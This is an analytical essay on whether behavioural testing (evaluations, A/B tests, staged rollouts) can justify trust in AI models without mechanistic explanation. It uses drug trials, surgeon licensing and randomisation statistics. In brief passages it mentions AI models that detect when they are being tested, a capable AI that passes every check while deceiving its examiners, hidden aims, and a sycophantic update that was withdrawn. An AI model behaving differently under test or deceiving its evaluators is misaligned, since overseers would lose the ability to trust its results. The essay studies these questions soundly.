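# Can large-scale behavioural experiments justify trust in AI without an explanation of how it works?

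## What would it mean to have good reason to trust an AI system?

Companies that run AI chatbots replace their models several times a year, and before each replacement somebody has to decide whether the new model is fit for release. Suppose a company's new model scores well on tests of mathematics, coding and safety. The company has also given it to a small, randomly chosen share of users for two weeks, and they liked it somewhat better than other users liked the old one. The staff know how they trained the model and have watched it answer a great many questions, but nobody at the company can explain why it gives the answers it gives.

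Whether behavioural experiments can justify trust in an AI system without an explanation of how it works is a question about evidence. Medicine raises a similar question, because doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work. But AI models reach hundreds of millions of people and do a far wider range of things than a drug does.

### Evidence from behaviour

So far, the company has only behavioural evidence about its model, meaning anything learned from the model's inputs and outputs without looking at its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks compute, describes this mathematically. A model is a function f from a set X of possible inputs to a set of outputs. A tester sees the pairs (x, f(x)) for the inputs x in some finite test set D, which is a subset of X. For a chatbot,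 D is a tiny part of X, because X contains every text that anyone could type. Relying on behavioural evidence means reasoning from D to the rest of X, or at least to the inputs that users will actually produce.

Such evidence comes in several forms. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gathers it. Staff first test a candidate model on stored collections of prompts before any user has access to it, which is called offline evaluation. Experts also talk to the model, partly to catch what the automatic tests miss. Safety evaluations can block a launch, and for the most capable models, people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. Once the model has passed the safety checks, a small number of users get it in an A/B test.

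An A/B test randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares their outcomes. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on such experiments (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020), describes one at Microsoft's search engine Bing. In 2012 an employee suggested longer headlines for advertisements, and more than six months passed before a developer tried the idea on a random portion of users. Within hours an alarm went off because revenue was too high to be believable. The increase was real, and at 12% it was worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Nobody had predicted it, and the experiment showed that the longer headlines raised revenue without showing why. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the headlines, so a difference too large for chance must come from the headlines.

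Someone still has to choose which measures to compare. Bing did not judge its experiments by revenue alone, because a page full of advertisements would earn more for a while but drive people away. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model.

If the A/B test goes well, a cautious company begins a staged rollout. It releases the model to a growing share of users, perhaps 1%, then 10%, then all of them, with monitoring and the option to withdraw at each step. Monitoring continues after full release and yields the most realistic evidence, though by then any fault affects real people. Withdrawal also takes time. When OpenAI pulled an update in April 2025, it needed about 24 hours to restore the previous model.

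### What an explanation would add

A mechanistic explanation is an account of the internal parts and steps that produce a model's behaviour, good enough to predict what changing them would do. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a small example. Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced what happened inside it. A pattern of internal activity that stands for Dallas set off one for Texas, which together with one for "capital" set off one for Austin. If this account is right, suppressing the Texas pattern should stop the model from answering correctly. A model that had merely memorised "Austin" as the reply to that question would also answer correctly, but it would still do so with the Texas pattern suppressed.

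Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's own. The first kind can get every output right and still describe a process the model doesn't use. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), sets four conditions for a valid explanation: it must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false.

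Interpretability researchers try to read or explain a model's internal workings. They start from the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input.

Ordinary software has much less need for such research, because a programmer wrote each behaviour in. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For chatbots, there is a further round in which the company scores their responses and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody writes down a method for answering questions. As Barez and colleagues put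 it, engineers specify how the model learns, but not what it learns. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built".

A researcher with access to a neural network can read every weight exactly, record every activation, repeat any run and alter any value halfway through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could see and move each atom at will. The researcher still lacks a higher-level description of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the physical implementation of a computation, the algorithm it carries out, and the goal the algorithm serves. The researcher can directly observe the implementation, which consists largely of matrix multiplications, but not the algorithm. Even someone who has written out all the multiplications behind one answer has to run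 the model again to find out the next, and the result is behavioural evidence.

Researchers disagree about how hard neural networks are to understand. For years, the usual explanation for the difficulty was that single neurons, the small computing units of a network, each mix several unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected this explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately in the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job. A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But understanding individual neurons does not yet explain how the whole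 model works. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs per token (roughly, per word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Two leading interpretability teams have adopted more modest goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems, and Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A company deciding whether to release an AI system in late 2026 cannot wait for a full explanation of how it works.

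### Trust as a prediction with a scope

Trust can be just a feeling, and an attractive interface may be enough to produce it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a way that can be tested. On this account, a person trusts a model when they accept a risk in the belief that the model will keep to some contract in some context, for instance to classify medical samples correctly. The trust is warranted if the model's actual ability to keep the contract causes it. The paper proposes testing this by making the model worse and seeing whether the trust falls. Trust based on the look of the interface would not fall, so it is unwarranted even when the model is good.

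For the company with the new chatbot, good scores support confidence only to the extent that a worse model would have scored lower. Jacovi and colleagues therefore see trust based on behaviour as ultimately trust in the evaluation scheme. The test data must be accurate and representative, real use must stay close to them, and the measure must capture what the contract promises.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, writes the same thought as a probability:

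P(S = 1 | B)

Here S = 1 means that the model succeeds on the contract, and B stands for all the evidence about its behaviour. The contract specifies the tasks, the range of inputs the model will face and the rule for counting success. If any of these changes, the probability can change too, even if the model and the evidence stay the same. The question of whether a chatbot is trustworthy is therefore incomplete without a contract. The same chatbot might deserve a probability of 0.99 for drafting polite emails and a far lower one for advising on drug doses.

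Justified trust in this sense is a prediction about how a system will behave, supported by evidence and limited to stated conditions. It also has to guide how people act. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as justified when a person's behaviour is appropriate to how trustworthy the system is. By this definition, it is a mistake to avoid a trustworthy system as well as to rely on an untrustworthy one.

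How strong the support can be depends on whether testers can sample the situations in question. When they can draw many examples from the conditions the contract covers, Shen calls the process estimation. As in an opinion poll, the error bars shrink as the sample grows. When testers cannot sample the conditions, because nobody has specified them or they have not yet arisen, they have to infer the model's behaviour there from its behaviour elsewhere. Shen advocates behavioural evidence and holds that people can trust a model without seeing inside it, but a larger sample does not by itself turn inference into estimation.

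### Four claims

A company that says it trusts its new model may be making any of four predictions. They are listed here in order of how strong the evidence for them must be, each with an invented example.

1. Version B is better than version A on average for present users. Over two weeks, say, users of the new model marked 82% of the answers they rated as helpful, against 80% for the old one.
2. A known failure occurs at no more than a given rate in present use. The model misstates the maximum safe dose in at most one in 10,000 conversations about medicines.
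3. No catastrophic failure will occur over the system's lifetime. In all its conversations until the company retires it, the model never gives anyone working help with a biological weapon.
4. The model would behave well in situations nobody has tried. If a firm handed it sole control of a computer network for a month, which no firm has ever done, it would keep to its instructions and report its own mistakes.

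The claim about averages compares two models, so it can be true even if both are bad. It can also be true when the new model leaves some people worse off. If the new model pleases ninety-nine users in a hundred a little more but encourages the hundredth to stop taking a necessary medicine, the average rating may well go up.

A bound on a failure rate is more useful to a hospital, for example, because it does not depend on how bad the previous version was. But people can only measure the rate of a failure they have already thought of and can recognise when it happens.

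The company can estimate averages and failure rates for present use by drawing samples today. It is harder to show that the chatbot will go its whole lifetime without a catastrophe, partly because of scale. If the chatbot holds 100 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations would happen about every ten days, but a test of a million conversations would almost certainly miss it. The company also cannot sample next year's users and requests, and the model itself may change. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model keeps changing after release, the test results describe an earlier snapshot of it.

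The claim that a model behaves well in untried situations is about what it would do in them, even if they never arise. A model with a disastrous flaw might never receive the request that triggers it. Its deployment would then be free of catastrophe by luck, but the claim would still be false. Nobody can draw a sample of untried situations, so any support for the claim has to come from some reason to think that they resemble the tried ones in the respects that matter. A mechanistic explanation could be such a reason.

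Barez and colleagues come close to saying that trust in an AI system requires an explanation of how it works. They write that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that mechanistic methods are most needed for purposes such as providing guarantees beyond the tested inputs. They also warn that finding a mechanism does not ensure control over it and that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, so the explanation needed may not be available.

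The company with the new chatbot has direct evidence that its users prefer the new model on average, and some evidence about the failures its testers thought to look for. If it releases the model to everyone, it is also betting that no future conversation will lead to catastrophe and that the model will handle whatever people try next.

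## We trust drugs and doctors without full explanations, so why not AI?

Like companies that release chatbots they cannot explain, doctors routinely prescribe drugs without fully knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium for mood disorders for more than half a century, and why it works remains uncertain. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used both examples to argue that medicine should judge AI systems by their accuracy and stop insisting on explanations. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, a reply to London, concedes that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems outright.

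### The case for trusting what works

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine affiliated with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, makes the same comparison in the institute's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). Doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs, and by Shah's account nobody fully knows how most of them work. Doctors use them anyway because randomised trials have convinced them that the drugs help. Shah thinks careful testing can also convince people to rely on an AI model, much as they rely on weather forecasts that keep turning out right without asking how they were made.

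The argument starts from the premise that people are right to take well-tested drugs even when nobody understands how they work. Trials must be what justifies taking these drugs, since no explanation is available. AI models can go through trials too, and more easily, because a model can answer a million test questions without putting a patient at risk. The argument concludes that people should be as willing to rely on a model with a good enough trial record as they are on a drug with one.

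Most people would accept that we trust drugs without full explanations. Whether trials alone justify that trust is less certain, but medical history offers some support, because explanations have badly misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would keep the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Researchers once gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they would work.

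London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice" when causal knowledge is this incomplete. It gives patients fewer correct diagnoses in exchange for explanations that may be wrong.

Explanations can also make doctors distrust a good model. Shah describes a system for predicting deaths in hospital that relied on clues such as a visit from a priest. A doctor who learned this might stop trusting the system, because the visit has nothing to do with why the patient is dying. But if the system predicts that a patient has a day to live, and nine of its last ten such predictions were right, the doctor knows enough to call the family. In other cases an explanation makes people trust a model too much. Researchers at Microsoft asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. When an apartment was unusual,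 such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the model's calculations deferred to its bad predictions more than people who could not.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* objects that London too quickly assumes that a more accurate system will make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore an accurate system they don't understand, or misread its output, so a less accurate but more interpretable system could leave patients better off. Accuracy and benefit can differ in this way, but a trial can measure benefit directly. If researchers randomly assign hospitals to one system or the other and count how many patients recover, they will learn which is better without explaining how either works. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on accuracy scores to measure benefit, but it doesn't weaken the case for trials.

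Shah makes an exception for automated systems that deny people bail, loans, housing or job interviews. He wants the law to require a causal explanation for these decisions, so that others can check whether they were fair.

### When is a record good enough?

The idea that a good record can justify belief is old in philosophy. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone knows how the process works. People were right to trust their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this view to medicine under the name computational reliabilism. In the paper's example, hospital staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program if the program gets doses right most of the time.

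Durán and Jongsma's formal version compares two probabilities. Suppose the program has just produced a set of correct doses. The next set is more likely to be correct if the program is reliable than if it is unreliable and was lucky. The first set doesn't show which is true, since it would look the same either way. To find out, Durán and Jongsma would compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether the results hold when its assumptions change, and consider how earlier uses turned out and experts' opinions of it.

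They also argue that explanations cannot replace such a record. Suppose a second program explains a diagnosis of skin cancer by highlighting the parts of a photograph that mattered most. That program is also an algorithm and may mislead, so to be sure of it, someone would have to explain how it works, then explain that explanation, and so on. But if a good record can justify trust in an unexplained diagnosis, it can also justify trust in an unexplained second program, provided that researchers can test the second program's predictions, as they could in the Dallas example.

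Durán and Jongsma are not quite consistent about transparency. They argue that trust does not require it, but also call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues noticed the conflict in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021). In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma presented their approach as a genuine alternative to transparency, and added that trust comes in degrees and that others may extend their list of indicators.

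Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. If an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, two doctors may both believe it, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the antibiotics have side effects.

Véliz and colleagues raise a more damaging problem, which is that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, an algorithm that judges the severity of patients' cancers has learned that people in one postal district tend to have severe forms. This is a good rule because the district has a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still applies the rule, so it overrates cancers from the district and surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm. These unnecessary operations are hard to spot, and Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised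 trial would expose them, not the indicators of computational reliabilism. They add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information.

### Is it enough to be able to run the model?

Shen makes the boldest claim for behavioural evidence, arguing that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a black box at will is both. Shen describes four levels of access to a model. At the first, people do not know that the model exists, although it may be making decisions about them. At the second, they know about it but can run it only a little, perhaps through a website that limits their requests. At the third, they can run it as often as they like, on any input. At the fourth, they can also see how it works.

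Shen argues that running a model on arbitrary inputs is enough, without seeing inside it, because whether the model keeps its contract depends only on what it does with the inputs the contract covers, and anyone who can run it on those inputs can observe that. Shen uses software to show that seeing inside would not be enough by itself. Engineers can read every line of a complex program, but they still test it because programs that look right often fail. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned of bugs in code that he had proved correct but never tried.

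This works for a tester with unlimited time. A tester who can run any input still hasn't run them all, and Shen admits that the effort needed in practice can be enormous. The tester also has to know which inputs matter, and can't learn from access to the model what future users will type. Shen further assumes that a model is a fixed tool, which gives the same output for the same input and random seed. That is less true of a service whose owner replaces the model every few months than of a program on a disk.

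Shen does think that examining a model's internals can be useful. Doing so can yield conclusions from less data, and it can help people who have not managed to define precisely what they want from a model. It is especially good at exposing faults. Researchers found that one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon, so they could infer that it would do badly on sauce without spoons. Raising trust this way is harder. In Shen's view, dozens of reassuring findings about a model's internals would still be weaker evidence than watching the model succeed.

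### Licensing a surgeon and licensing a model

Patients let surgeons operate on them without any theory of what goes on in a surgeon's brain. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, base a detailed scheme for AI on this comparison. A surgeon earns the right to operate in a defined role through training, examinations and supervised practice. After that, professional bodies monitor results, patients can sue for malpractice, and the authorities can withdraw the right to practise. Examiners authorise surgeons on their performance and may ask how a disease works, but they do not ask for the neural process behind each decision.

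Konrad and colleagues accept what they call the open-box principle, that knowing how a model works can provide important evidence for using it safely. But they consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the decisive test for release. They think such knowledge is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes.

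Their scheme authorises specific uses of a model, not the model itself, because a model's abilities are very uneven. They cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex managerial problem correctly. A single permit for the model would cover both the tasks it helps with and those it makes worse. Under the scheme, a company could get permission to draft letters with a model but not to diagnose patients with it, and a second company using the same model would need its own authorisation.

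Evidence for a particular use can come from the model's behaviour, its internals, independent reviewers, and affected experts and members of the public. The way to check outputs depends on the field. A proof assistant can determine whether a mathematical proof is valid. Clinical trials and A/B tests give probable answers, and decisions about people's rights require institutions that can hear appeals. Konrad and colleagues then propose a six-component report on each deployment, called Verification Coverage.

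| Component | What it records | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the authorised purpose | Share of queries inside the declared scope |
| Verifier strength | Whether anyone can check the outputs | A check for each output, and evidence that evaluators stay accurate as models approach their own ability |
| Monitoring maturity | Whether anyone would notice failures and changes after release | A statistically valid surveillance plan |
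| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible | A named party in the deployment record |
| Contestability | Whether affected people can obtain reasons and appeal | A documented appeal route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | What would lead to withdrawal, and how | Thresholds set in advance, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act |

For a deployment d, each component i gets a score vᵢ(d), which is 1 if the component is present and well enough documented and 0 if it is not. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

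VC(d) = min vᵢ(d)

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to write letters to patients and meets five of the six requirements, but has no way for patients to complain. Its average score is about 0.83, but its lowest is 0, so the hospital does not get authorisation. Better test results cannot make up for the missing complaints process. If the lowest score were 1, the authorities could consider the deployment, but they may still turn it down.

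Medicine, where the analogy comes from, does not meet this standard for its own AI devices. Konrad and colleagues rated several existing systems of regulation, though only as an illustration, and placed medicine high on domain coverage, verifier strength and accountability but low on monitoring. They cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of the documents for 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 62 of them (9.0%) included a prospective study for monitoring the device once it was on the market. Some manufacturers may do monitoring that the documents leave out. Even so, there is little sign of such supervision for most of these devices, which is a problem for anyone who defends opaque AI by pointing to how society supervises opaque drugs and surgeons.

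One objection is that people use a chatbot for almost anything, so nobody can authorise it one use at a time. Konrad and colleagues reply that general training does not bring general authority, and that whoever builds the model into consequential work is responsible for verification. This suits a hospital or a bank better than the chatbot's maker, which offers one product to everyone for no declared purpose. In fields where nobody can check the outputs, their scheme bars the model from making consequential decisions alone, though a named human may still take its advice and answer for the decision.

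They also grant that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect hidden aims. But they deny that inspection should therefore be a general requirement for release, partly because a model can represent a danger internally and still not mention it in its output.

One weakness of the surgeon comparison is that surgeons are human. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, support the comparison in general, arguing that people trust each other by asking for reasons, testing the answers and checking for consistency, and that users could treat AI systems in the same way. But they acknowledge that people have an advantage with each other because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history. An examiner who watches a candidate perform ten operations can assume a good deal about the eleventh. A model, however, can have one ability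 and lack a closely related one. In 2024, Fu and colleagues found that language models could recognise letters but could not reliably count them, which would be very strange in a person. Chater and Myers point out that human explanations are often unreliable too, and that people cope by cross-examining one another. They accept that a capable AI system might pass every such check and still be deceiving its questioners.

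### Why some philosophers still want a mechanism

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety calls for functional understanding, meaning an account of how the parts of a trained system work together to produce its behaviour. Testers can rarely try every input, so someone has to predict how the system will handle the rest. Their main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook write that no one could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability tests. Goh and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that responded both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain. An airport scanner with the same weakness might miss a weapon with a harmless word written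 on it.

A defender of black-box models can reply that anyone who thinks of putting a label on an apple can test the idea in a minute, and that a behavioural test did demonstrate the flaw. But testers lacked a reason to try it. Knowing about the neurons provides one. It also suggests how far the problem extends, since the same neurons should make the model vulnerable to many other labels on many other objects. This fits Shen's view that looking inside a model is best for finding faults. Looking inside is less useful for showing that no faults remain, unless the explanation covers everything in the model that could matter.

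Nobody had such an account of a whole model in 2024. Kästner and Crook's most complete example is the part of the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects curves. It involves more than 50,000 parameters, and researchers described what they do in a few sentences of English. Kästner and Crook concede that such work takes a great deal of time and money, that it might only be worthwhile when the stakes are high, and that it will not predict every effect of a model on the society that uses it. They hope that findings about one model will often transfer to others and that researchers can automate part of the work.

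Philosophers of medicine debated this question before it was applied to AI. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that these sciences base causal claims on both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism connects the two. The view that establishing a causal claim normally requires both is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Asking for a mechanism is reasonable. For example, people who carry lighters get more lung cancer, but no plausible mechanism leads from a lighter to a tumour, which is a good reason to look for another cause, such as smoking.

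Taken strictly, though, the thesis seems to imply that nobody had established that aspirin relieves pain until someone discovered how it does so. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) rejects the demand for an identified mechanism as bad methodology. It contrasts this demand with a "black box stance", the view that epidemiologists can and should infer causes from their data without worrying about mechanisms.

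Whether neural networks and drugs satisfy the thesis depends on how much evidence of a mechanism it requires. Illari shows in *Mechanistic evidence* that Russo and Williamson did not specify this, or which mechanism they meant. If it is enough to know that some mechanism exists, every neural network qualifies, because its outputs follow from arithmetic that anyone with the weights can repeat. If the details must be known, most of Shah's 4,900 drugs do not qualify. Evidence of a mechanism is least needed when an experimenter assigns the cause at random, as Microsoft did with Bing's longer headlines, because random assignment already deals with the problem of the lighter. It is more useful when somebody wants to apply the result to people who were not in the experiment.

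The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright have warned against reading too much into randomised trials. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* summarises three of their points. Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average over many trials, so they may differ in any one trial. An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The average effect may be of little practical use when the treatment's effect varies greatly from person to person.

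An invented drug shows how this last point becomes a problem when a treatment moves to new patients. Suppose the drug adds 10 points on some scale of health for people who have a certain enzyme and takes away 5 points from people who lack it. If a share p of the population has the enzyme, the average effect is

10p − 5(1 − p)

In a trial where 80% of the patients have the enzyme, patients on the drug gain 7 points on average. In a country where only 20% have it, patients on the same drug lose 2 points on average. The trial was sound, but doctors in the other country couldn't have predicted this loss from its headline result. They needed to know that the enzyme matters and how common it is among their patients. Knowing how the drug works is one way to learn that the enzyme matters.

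The other way is to run a second trial in the new country, which would reveal the harm without anyone needing to understand the biochemistry. For drugs this is often the better option, because theories about them so often turn out to be wrong. But it only works if the new population already exists, someone recognises that it may be different, and the trial takes place before people rely on the drug.

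### What the drug analogy takes for granted

Trials can justify trust in aspirin partly because of what aspirin is and how people use it. The same argument applies to an AI system only if four conditions hold.

Test results justify trust only if the thing tested stays the same. The aspirin on sale this year contains the same molecule as the aspirin in old trials, so the results of those trials still apply. But a company can retrain its AI model, change the model's instructions, or connect it to new tools, and any of these changes may make old test results obsolete.

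A trial must be representative of real use. In a drug trial, the patients must resemble the people who will later take the drug. A chatbot trial must also cover the requests and situations that will arise in real use, in roughly the right proportions, because the same person can ask for a recipe in the morning and for legal advice at night.

Testing can justify trust without a full explanation only if harms are either limited in scale or frequent enough to measure. Drug trials reveal common side effects. They may miss a rare one, but it harms the people who took the drug, a few at a time, and doctors can report the cases and stop prescribing it. The analogy breaks down if a single failure of an AI system could do enormous damage, including to people who never used it, before anyone could learn from smaller failures.

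For a test to justify trust, the subject must not react to being tested. A pill works the same way whether or not someone is running a trial. Patients do react, so researchers give some of them a placebo and conceal who got what. Surgeons know when an examiner is in the room, and some AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. For surgeons, hospitals have a further safeguard because they can track what happens to patients over years of everyday work.

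## What does an A/B test of a model measure, and how precisely?

An A/B test is the software equivalent of the randomised trials that persuade doctors to prescribe drugs nobody fully understands, but it is usually much faster. Microsoft can give a new AI model to a random sample of programmers and have results within two weeks.

### Running the experiment

GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft product, suggests code as programmers type. It used to rely on three models: one to finish the code at the cursor, one to propose changes nearby and one to propose changes further away. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft merged them into a single model in two phases and tested each phase on live users.

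Experimenters begin by choosing the unit they will assign at random, usually a user or a conversation. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, recommend assigning users and giving each one the same version at every visit. Assigning conversations would give a company more units to compare, but the same person could use both models, and the company could not tell which one had led that person to return the following week.

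Software then assigns each user to a group, typically by running the user's ID through a scrambling function that makes the assignment effectively random but always the same for that user. Microsoft drew a small fraction of the eligible users of its code editor and split them equally between the old models and the new one.

Splitting users equally between the two versions gives the most precise comparison, but Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise giving the new version to a smaller share of users at first in case it has a glaring fault. Both versions should run at the same time, and the test should last at least a week because people behave differently at weekends. Most of Microsoft's experiments ran for 7 to 14 days, and the shortest ran for 5.

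During the test, the system logs what users do. Copilot's logs showed how many suggestions each programmer accepted or dismissed, how quickly suggestions appeared, and how much of the accepted code was still there five minutes later. Opinions are harder to collect. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) invited users to rate a coding agent each time it finished a piece of work, but users rated only about 5% of interactions.

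At the end of the test, analysts compare the two groups' averages. The company should choose the metric that will decide the outcome before the test begins, so that nobody can pick whichever measure happened to improve. Microsoft named its targets before each experiment, along with guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse. In the first phase, suggestions appeared 6.77% sooner and the models produced 58.93% less text per response, with no statistically significant worsening in the guardrails.

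An A/B test measures the effect of everything that differs between the two groups, which is often more than the model. In Copilot's second phase, a new model and changes to the editor together reduced dismissed suggestions by 10.06% per user, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another experiment, Microsoft kept the model the same and stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again, which reduced dismissals by 22.40%.

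### Why randomisation works without an explanation

Suppose a company wants to know how a new chatbot affects one user, Ana. Her outcome would be Y(1) with the new model and Y(0) with the old one, so the effect on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). But Ana gets only one of the models, so the company sees only one of the two outcomes. This is known as the fundamental problem of causal inference (Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*).

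A company can't solve the problem for Ana, but it can solve it for the average user. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome that the change causes across the users in the experiment:

average treatment effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E is the average over all of those users. The table shows how many answers each of four invented users would find helpful in a week. It gives both outcomes for every user, which no real company could observe.

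| User | Old model, Y(0) | New model, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dev | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The company gives the new model to two of the four at random. If it picks Ana and Ben, they average 5 helpful answers while Carla and Dev average 2.5 with the old model, so the estimated effect is 2.5. If it picks Ana and Carla, the estimate is −2.5. The other four possible pairs give estimates of 2, 0, 4.5 and −0.5. The six estimates average exactly 1, the true effect.

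This works for any numbers in the table. A coin toss has nothing to do with how much a user would like either model, so the users who get the new model are, on average over all possible tosses, typical of everyone:

E[Y | new model] = E[Y(1)] and E[Y | old model] = E[Y(0)]

The company can observe both left-hand sides, and the difference between them is the average treatment effect. The argument uses no facts about how the models work, why users like them, or what else affects their ratings. Deaton and Cartwright criticise the prestige of such trials in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), but they call this theorem remarkable because it requires so few assumptions. A company can therefore learn how releasing a model affects the average user in the experiment without understanding anything about the model.

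The main assumption is that one user's assignment does not affect another's outcome. It would fail if, for example, a user given the new model shared its answers with a user given the old one.

Without random assignment, even a huge amount of data can mislead. Kohavi and his co-authors give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, whose subscribers are less likely to cancel if they have seen more error messages and crashes. This happens because people who use the software heavily see more crashes and are also less likely to cancel, not because crashes make them loyal. If Microsoft assigned crashes at random, heavy users would be equally common in both groups and the misleading pattern would disappear.

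The theorem covers only averages. Deaton and Cartwright point out that it does not extend to the median effect, for example. It also does not show how many people a change harms. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with the old model and 82% with the new one. The new model could have won over 2% of users and lost nobody, or it could have won over all 20% who disliked the old model and lost another 18% of users who had liked it. Both would produce the same results in both groups, so a larger experiment would not help distinguish them.

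### When the experiment knew better than the experts

Longer advertising headlines raised Bing's revenue by 12%, which shows how useful this kind of knowledge can be. The idea was one of hundreds, and it increased revenue more than any other in Bing's history. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period and found no significant damage to the main measures of users' experience.

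According to the textbook, Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, but a simple change produces such a large gain only once every few years. Experts often misjudge smaller changes too. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve. At Google, about 10% of experiments led to a change in the business. These teams had reasons to believe in their ideas, as did the developers of failed drugs.

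Some scientists still find results of this kind unsatisfying. *Causality, mediation and time* repeats a remark that randomisation is "the ultimate black box". It also repeats the point that most scientists would hesitate to recommend a treatment if all they knew was that it had done better in a trial. This mattered little to Bing because it planned to show the headlines to the same kind of people on the same page as in the test.

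### How many users does it take?

In the example with four users, the estimate was right on average but could be as low as −2.5 or as high as 4.5. Larger groups bring it closer to the truth. Statisticians measure the typical size of the error with the standard error:

SE = √(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups, and s₀² and s₁² are the variances of the outcome within them, which measure how much users' outcomes differ. Athey and Imbens show that this formula tends to overstate the uncertainty when the effect varies from user to user.

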